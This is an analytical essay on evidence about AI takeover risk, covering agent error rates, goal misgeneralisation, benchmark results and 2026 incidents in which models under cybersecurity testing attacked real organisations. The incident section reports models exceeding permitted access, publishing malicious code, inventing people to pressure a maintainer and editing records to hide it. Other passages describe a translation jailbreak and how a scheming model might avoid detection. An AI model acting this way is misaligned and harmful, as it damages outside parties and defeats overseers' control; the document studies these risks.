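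This study is too small to provide much evidence about rare disasters. Each model made 955 attempts in the basic test, and an agent that completed them all without a serious error could still make one about every 300 attempts. For comparison, the American aviation regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the best models of late 2026 may well be more reliable. But newer models are not always more reliable. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a fault that had seemed to be going away. This is one commentator's opinion, though Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback on the model was negative.

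### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a 500-step plan right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the plan, its chance of completing the plan is 0.99^500, or 0.66%. If the agent corrects nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance rises to 0.999^500, or 61%.

The agent makes just as many mistakes in both cases, so the outcome depends on how many it can repair. An agent writing software can try again after a failed test, but one that has made a security engineer suspicious can't undo that. The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard and that one error doesn't make the next more likely, conditions that real plans rarely meet.

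Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model that doesn't require anyone to count steps. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. The chance of completing a task of length t is

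S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's time horizon. Each extra T halves the chance. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

With a time horizon T of 27 hours, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Its chance of completing a month-long task of 167 working hours, a little over six time horizons, would be 1.4%. T is uncertain, and values between 12 and 62 hours would put that chance anywhere from less than 0.01% to about 15%.

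The constant-hazard model fits best if a task is a chain of parts and failing at any one means failing at the whole. Ord found that it matched METR's data on AI agents about as well as METR's own curve did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model at the time, the horizon at 80% success was a quarter of the horizon at 50%, and the formula predicts about a third. The constant-hazard model matched human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than a fifth of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant hazard would have put their success rate on the twelve-hour tasks well under 1%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, though Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

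### Does failure get less likely as a task goes on?

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data pointed to a falling risk of failure. The formula then becomes S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k), where k = 1 is the constant hazard and a k below 1 means that the risk falls over time. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6 and a horizon of 27 hours, the results are very different from those under a constant hazard.

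| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 8.7 hours | about 4 hours |
| Task length at 99% success | about 23 minutes | about 1.4 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 1.4% | about 13% |

Both changes are concerning for existential risk. The agent is less dependable on the short tasks people are most likely to trust it with, and about nine times as likely to complete a month-long plan. But the figures at the extremes are very unreliable. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, which is why Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

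There is also a more basic problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows in detail that a falling curve of this kind can appear even if the risk never falls within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks (the hard ones) and 100 hours on the other half (the easy ones). Its average success rate would drop from 75% on one-hour tasks to 47% on ten-hour tasks, but only to 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The agent would seem to become safer after ten hours because it would already be failing at nearly all the hard tasks, so the average would depend almost entirely on the easy ones.

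Zhao then gave two small open models chains of simple sums, in which each sum used the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 sums right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain had 24 sums, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 sums to 96. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

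So a step can become harder just because it belongs to a longer task, which neither of Ord's formulas allows for. These were toy problems, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens to the strongest agents in real work. Zhao also reanalysed METR's data using repeated attempts at the same tasks, and found no sign that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For some of the best models, the results suggested that it rises. That conclusion assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one, and Zhao's experiment shows that this can be false.

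Zhao found that when Qwen3-8B got the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about what it was on short tasks. This suggests that checking each stage of a project before the next one begins could reduce errors. A company can have people do that checking, but a model plotting against the company would have to check its own work.

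### A hundred tries

A 1.4% chance of success is less reassuring if a model can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 76% (1 − 0.986^100). At 13% per attempt, at least one success would be almost certain.

However, attempts by the same model are not independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data which found that in 83% of cases, a model passed all of its attempts at a task or failed all of them. If attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Often a model either can do a particular task or can't. In the extreme case, 1.4% of plans would always work and the rest never would, so a hundred attempts at one plan would be no more likely to succeed than a single attempt. The real chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is probably between 1.4% and 75%, and closer to 75% if the model varies its plan each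 time.

The sum also assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose defenders notice one failed attempt in twenty, and that noticing one puts an end to the whole campaign. The chance of success then falls from 75% to about 22%. If they notice every second failure, it is under 3%. (These detection rates are made up, but they show how much depends on them.)

Unreliability therefore gives real protection against a takeover that needs a long secret plan. Such a plan has many steps, some of them irreversible, and one visible mistake may lead people to switch the model off. The protection is much weaker when each attempt takes little effort and failures don't stand out. A model sending fraudulent emails or looking for security flaws can fail thousands of times without being stopped, because companies see failed attacks every day and don't investigate most of them.

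A model's errors offer no protection once people have trusted it with a decision. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish between an assistant whose work a person reviews and an agent whose output takes effect immediately. If both succeed 90% of the time and fail unpredictably, the assistant may still be very useful while the agent is unacceptable. During a nuclear alert, a single unchecked error could cause a disaster.

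Better self-knowledge would make models safer in some cases and more dangerous in others. A model that could predict its own failures could pass a difficult decision to a person. If it had dangerous aims, it could also recognize that a plan was likely to fail and drop it before anyone saw it.

### Accidents or a wrong goal?

The kind of failure also matters. A model might fail because it gets muddled, or because it consistently pursues something its developers didn't want. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times to try to find out which is more common.

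Imagine a multiple-choice question to which the right answer is A. If a model chooses C every time, its error is entirely bias, in the statistical sense of a consistent deviation from the right answer. If its wrong answers are scattered among B, C and D, much of the error is variance. The researchers split the total error accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

Incoherence here means variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always goes wrong in the same way, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

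Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In one example about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

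Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to get there steadily.

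Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

If they are right, a takeover becomes less likely, because copies of a model that errs inconsistently would undo one another's work, and plans that took weeks would fail. Redundancy would also reduce these errors. When the researchers averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Averaging works for quiz answers but not for actions that can't be undone. It also wouldn't help if a model consistently pursued a wrong goal, since every copy would make the same error. And inconsistent errors could still cause a disaster such as the power plant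 meltdown.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objects that incoherence measures only the make-up of a model's errors, not how often they occur. A model that hardly ever fails could count as highly incoherent if its few failures were random, and a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that when a small model is consistently wrong, it is usually because it lacks the ability to do better, not because it has a different goal. One reader added that the main result might be trivial. People and monkeys also make more random mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no obvious reason for hostile behaviour to increase at the same rate.

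The researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications, and they revised their blog post. But one of them maintained that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM answers that such a model could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. That seems right, since an experiment can detect only behaviour that occurs during it.

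*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, whereas a longer one can make more of them look plausible. If so, the scatter in answers would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

There is still good evidence that models of 2025 failed in more scattered ways when they worked for longer on problems with known answers. These tests provide little evidence about whether a model able to take control would try to. Hägele and colleagues warn about a kind of consistent failure that their result doesn't rule out, in which developers reward the wrong thing and the model learns to pursue it. Mowshowitz's complaint about Astra fits this description, because the model seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will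 rate highly, even if the user wanted something else.

### Are these just engineering faults?

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people read too much into models' faults. He says models make up facts because they complete patterns overconfidently from incomplete data, which requires no intention to deceive, and repeat human prejudices because their training text contains them. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong, seems to him almost the opposite of what theories of takeover predict, since it shows too much deference to people. He considers all of these faults observable problems that engineers have a good chance of fixing, rather than signs of a hostile superintelligence.

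This is a convincing account of where made-up facts come from. A model gains nothing by inventing a date. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of guessing on AA-Omniscience also supports the claim that engineers can reduce the problem. But the problem doesn't disappear by itself as models improve. Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' general index, and it still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer correctly.

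El Louadi's most optimistic claim is that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but the paper gives no source for it. A study by Rabanser and colleagues only partly supports the claim. Newer agents broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare, but the study was too small to establish such a large fall in rare catastrophic failures. Overall reliability, which they score separately from rule-breaking, hardly changed.

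Sycophancy also fits the argument less well than El Louadi thinks. People like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them instead of helping them, which is a mild case of misalignment with an ordinary cause.

A fault with an ordinary cause can still do great damage, as when an engineering error makes a bridge collapse. El Louadi's argument counts against the idea that today's errors reveal a mind preparing to take over, but it does little to show that the errors are harmless once people rely on the answers. For example, a sycophantic model is ill-suited to conspiracy but would still give bad advice to a leader who has already decided to attack.

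## Can present models handle situations unlike their training?

Suppose someone trains a program to tell cows from camels, using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The program does well on new photographs like these, but it labels a cow on a beach "camel", because in training the colour of the ground was as good a clue as the shape of the animal. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it encounters in use.

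A shift from the training data is harder to define for a language model because its training text covers so much, including histories of coups, manuals on computer security and many stories about AI taking over the world. But there is no record of an AI system trying to take over while people resisted, so no model can have learned from one what works. Developers can let a model practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into a test network, but not a whole one against real resistance.

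Defenders would also face an unfamiliar situation. No government or company has ever fought off an AI takeover, and any AI system they used to watch for one would have learned from much smaller misdeeds. A weakness in unfamiliar situations could therefore cause either the takeover or the defence to fail. How much this weakness matters also depends on how unfamiliar the situation is, since a plan nobody has tried before can still consist of ordinary tasks, such as renting a server or writing a convincing email.

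### The argument from in-context learning

The best-known research argument against the threat concerns emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, and which nobody could predict from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Planning or deception might emerge in the same way.

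Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) proposed a less worrying explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a model shown three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" will usually label a fourth without further training. Lu and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had attributed abilities to the models' size that came from the examples in the prompt.

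Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, which AIwire's *Is AI an Existential Threat to Humanity's Future?* says covered 20 models from four families (GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA) and 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that, without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which needs only general language ability. Models with extra training in following instructions did better without examples, but Lu and colleagues say this is because the instruction triggers the same in-context learning that examples do.

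The University of Bath (2024), where one of the researchers works, announced the broad conclusion they drew from this: language models cannot acquire new skills independently, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". They reasoned that a model does only what its instructions, memory and command of language allow, so it will not develop a dangerous skill by itself, and people can predict and control it.

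If the finding is entirely right, it would count against one version of the takeover route, in which a model develops a talent for scheming that nobody gave it or knew about. It would not count against misuse, because a person who wants a weapon supplies instructions and examples, and Lu and colleagues found that models do well under exactly those conditions. The researchers conceded part of this. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, the Bath member of the team, mentioned fake news and fraud, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". But they didn't explain why misuse should stop at fraud. The finding is also irrelevant to the risk that a general trusts a model's bad advice, or that a society hands over its decisions because models follow instructions so well.

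Even as a case against takeover, the argument rules out less than it seems to. A model that needs an instruction to use an ability still has that ability, and people now give agents broad instructions and leave them to work for hours.

Lu and colleagues thought the finding would hold for later models. DailyAI's *Study challenges the narrative of AI posing an 'existential threat'* (2024) quotes them extending it to "any model which exhibits a propensity for hallucination", whatever its size. GPT-6.2 Astra still hallucinates, yet it can also work out the rules of games it has never seen, so hallucination was a poor test of a model's limits.

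In their survey, Berti and colleagues doubted that the finding by Lu and colleagues applied to reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained by rewarding correct solutions. They cited high scores in mathematics, programming and science. A defender of Lu and colleagues could fairly reply that these abilities are not emergent, because developers trained them deliberately. But then the finding is no longer reassuring, since it makes little difference to the danger whether a skill was intended or unexpected. The University of Bath had also announced that growing models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", but they gained them within about a year.

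### Small kiwis and tall towers

Sceptics often cite two papers from Apple in which models fail on slightly unfamiliar problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from a popular school-level arithmetic test into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. A pupil who understands the method should be able to solve a problem whether it involves 31 blocks or 47, but the models' scores usually fell, and they fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did.

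The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On problems of this kind, accuracy dropped by as much as 65% for the worst-affected model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, and by about 17% for o1-preview, then OpenAI's new reasoning model.

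Critics replied that some of the smaller drops could be chance, and that changing the numbers can make a sum harder. The researchers also hadn't tested people. A child might subtract the small kiwis too, because school problems rarely include irrelevant facts. These are good objections to the claim that models don't reason at all, but they don't fully explain the drop on the kiwi problems. That drop is a real weakness, because models used outside of tests will encounter many irrelevant facts.

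In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on gradually harder versions of the same puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 31 moves for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well up to a certain puzzle size and then failed completely. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Telling them the method didn't help much.

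A reply appeared within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models had to write out every move, and a tower of 15 discs needs 32,767 of them, which was more than they could fit into an answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one. Worse, some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may stay with whom, and with six or more pairs and a boat for three nobody can do it. The Apple team had marked the models wrong for failing. (Lawsen wrote the reply partly as a joke, with Claude as co-author, and it has mistakes of its own. Both of these points stand.)

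The reply doesn't explain one of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disc tower in 31 moves but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11, so lack of space can't be the reason. The Apple researchers suggested that the internet contains many solved towers but few solved crossings of that size. If so, this was distribution shift, with the model doing worse on a kind of problem that was rare in its training data.

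All the models in both papers are now obsolete, but the weakness remained in 2026, when Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents still did worse if someone reworded the instructions. People also concluded from these papers that language models can only repeat patterns from their training. Testing that claim required problems that could not have been in the training data.

### Games without instructions

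ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, comes close to being that test. It consists of small turn-based games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal. A model has to press buttons to see what they do, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. The games require only basic concepts such as objects and counting, so general knowledge is little help. People can solve all of them.

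A model's score also depends on how quickly it learns. According to the paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is

(h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed on a first attempt and a is the number the model needed. Exploring counts as well as solving. If the person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores 1% for that level. A model that needed twice as many actions as the person on every level would end up with 25%, so a low score can mean slow learning as well as failure.

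Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Even the blogger ddxgz, who had expected low scores, was surprised (*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%. On 4 December, ARC Prize released the newest results, which are higher still (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory system |
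|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The second also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next, and shortens the record when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

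The standard column is fairer for comparing models, but the other column is probably the better guide to danger, because anyone who puts an agent to serious use will give it the best memory available.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each game into a short set of logical rules and tracking the pieces in its own shorthand. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can only repeat what it saw in training.

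There are still reasons for caution. The developers had six months to find out what sort of game to expect, and they could train on the public ones, so the kind of problem may have been familiar even though the particular games were new. The games are also tiny. Their rules never change halfway through, nobody is trying to make the player lose, and the designers made sure that each has a goal a person can discover. A model with a high score can still annoy people at ordinary work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% and that users complained about its faults.

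### What LeCun and Marcus think now

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the summer's break-ins by AI agents were "totally preventable". He said the companies had built leaky sandboxes (closed-off test environments) and the agents had done what people asked of them.

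Less than two weeks later, in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports his two reasons. Outside mathematics and software development, LeCun said, AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He also said that because AI improves gradually in many fields, no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule over everyone.

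The software exception in the first reason is a large one, because software includes hacking and much of AI research, two of the abilities a takeover would most need. Progress is also not always gradual. The leading score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months of the test's launch. This is only one test, and a high score on it is far from the ability to take over the world, but it shows that a particular ability can go from nearly absent to strong before most people notice.

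LeCun may well be right about who was at fault for the break-ins, but his explanation is less reassuring about what models can do in unfamiliar situations. Even if the agents were only doing as asked, their skills kept working outside the environment their developers had planned for.

After Astra's result, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He said its use of symbolic rules vindicated his long-held view that AI would need them, but wrote that "THE key question" was how robust the ability is. He expected the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

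A week later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected a former Anthropic researcher's warning that humanity might not survive the next few years. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, but he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He mainly complains that people who predict extinction never explain in detail how a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead would kill them, and that they seem to know nothing about how wars work. This argument has less force against a permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

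Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported in October that Marcus expects AI to cost lives and considers the companies' self-regulation inadequate. Models' failures in unfamiliar situations are a good reason to expect deadly accidents, even for someone who thinks the same weakness rules out a takeover.

### A theorem doesn't fight back

The mathematics of 2026 is the most obvious evidence that present models can handle situations unlike their training. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. The Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. Because these problems were open, nobody had written down answers for a model to copy.

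All this is consistent with LeCun's view, since he makes an exception for mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, written two days after the proof was announced, Marcus (2026) describes the result as amazing but widely misunderstood. He points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the model for months. The two also relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics. Nothing like this exists for medicine or business. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

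The comparison with Deep Blue seems wrong. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas present language models prove theorems, write software and play unfamiliar games. The point about guidance is better, but it isn't reassuring about misuse, since a person misusing a model would guide it too. Marcus is surely right about checking. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and people could trust it only because independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checking programs.

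Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In a post that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. So the two men disagree mainly about how much of the world resembles the proof.

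Some dangerous work, like mathematics, produces results that are easy to check. An attack on a computer either succeeds or fails, and a model can try it thousands of times on copies of the software before touching the real target. A new way of training AI either raises the model's test scores or doesn't. In these fields, success in mathematics is fairly good evidence of what models can do now or will soon be able to do.

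Other parts of a takeover are very different from mathematics. They involve an opponent who changes tactics, hides information and may cut the power after the first failure, whereas a theorem stays the same while someone works on it and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Also, no program can check each of these steps in advance.

A superhuman Go program can lose consistently to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find positions that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, would misplay. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a large circle of stones, then surrounded and captured them before KataGo detected the danger. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat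 KataGo themselves.

KataGo isn't a language model, and language models are trained on a far broader range of material. Still, this gap remained even after KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself under simple, unchanging rules. A language model in conflict with humanity would probably have gaps too. However, the researchers could look for KataGo's gap by playing against a fixed copy of it as often as they liked. People would have the same advantage over a rogue model only if they still had a copy and enough time to study it.

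The proofs and games of 2026 show that present models can handle some new situations. They are much weaker evidence about whether models could handle months of conflict with people. Nobody has tested that ability, so models may or may not have it.

### When the skills carry over and the goal doesn't

Safety training can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In 2023, GPT-4 refused nearly all harmful requests in English. Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages rare on the internet, such as Zulu, and translated the answers back. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that 79% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of these languages. GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to understand the requests, but its refusal training had mostly been in English.

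A model that was equally bad at everything in new conditions would pose fairly little risk of takeover. It might stop following its instructions, but it would also do badly at whatever it tried next. The Zulu result is more worrying because the model kept its ability in the new situation but lost its restraint.

A related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the goal its developers intended does not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a clear case in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin, and a program playing the game is rewarded for touching it. In every training level, the coin was at the far right-hand end.

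After training, the program was very good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still jumped over the pits and avoided the monsters as skilfully as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to go right.

The program received a reward only for getting the coin, as the researchers intended. But on every training level, going to the right-hand end took the same actions and earned the same reward as getting the coin, so more practice on those levels could never have shown which of the two the program was learning. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, the program missed it much less often.

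A language model's intended goal might be to do what people really want, but in training this might coincide with the goal of getting a high rating. While people can judge the work, both goals lead to much the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when a model could get the rating without doing the work, or could stop people from rating it at all. Developers can train on small versions of this situation, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They can't include a real opportunity to escape human control, so a model's response to one depends on how its training generalises.

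Some people expect goals to generalise worse than skills. If a model is wrong about how computers work, its programs crash and the mistake can be corrected, but nothing similar corrects a slightly wrong goal once training is over. On the other hand, a model that understands people well should also be better at working out what they would want in a new situation. The CoinRun agent had no such understanding, but in language models it improves along with other abilities. However, a model can work out what people want without acting on it, and nobody has shown that understanding what people want reliably leads a model to do it.

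There is some evidence that a small amount of training can change a model's conduct broadly. Berti and colleagues review cases in which a little bad data, or training on one narrow task, made models misbehave much more widely. These cases suggest that good conduct could spread just as widely, which would make safety training more robust than the Zulu example implies.

ARC Prize can measure how well a model's skills carry over to a new game. It would be much harder to measure whether the model's goals would stay the same if it had a real chance to gain power, because a researcher would have to simulate that chance convincingly, and present models often detect when they are being tested.

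## Do present models act against their operators' wishes, and how dangerous is that judged to be?

To see what a model does when it has an opportunity to cause real harm, researchers usually have to simulate the opportunity. In 2026, several models got real opportunities, mostly because their testers made mistakes.

### What people asked for and what the models did

The serious cases all began as cybersecurity tests. In the usual kind, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a practice network and find a secret piece of data (the flag), and nobody asked the models to break into anything else.

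OpenAI was the first to disclose such an incident, on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models had left an isolated test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had compromised the systems of three organisations.

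That search missed some transcripts, as Anthropic admitted in September, and a fourth case turned up in August. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. (Using Claude to judge Claude is a weakness if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model under review.)

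| Model | Task | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | A cybersecurity test | Entered Hugging Face's systems | Unauthorised access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Find a flag | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a flag | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's | Bulk download of user data, deleted records |
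| Anthropic's internal research model | Find a flag | Attacked unrelated organisations, then stopped when it realised they were real | Access to one system |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find a flag | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems installed it, and the model got into a security firm's database |
| Claude Mythos 5, in a British test | Find a flag | Tried to get malicious code into a real software project | None found |

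The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran the test that produced the most elaborate deception. It gave seven models the same exercise, for 122 runs in total. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was by GPT-5.6 Sol.

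In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code. An agent also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had never seen a clearer example of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being instructed to.

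In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

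These cases don't show how often models go out of bounds in ordinary use, where hardly anyone asks a model to attack a network. Anthropic's first three cases occurred in six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500, and that total included every run in which a model might conceivably have reached the internet. In the British test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but the institute had given a very hard exercise to models with open access.

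### Whose mistake?

Some security specialists see these cases mainly as failures to contain the models. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that the British institute had run its agents without network restrictions, but found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes was similar.

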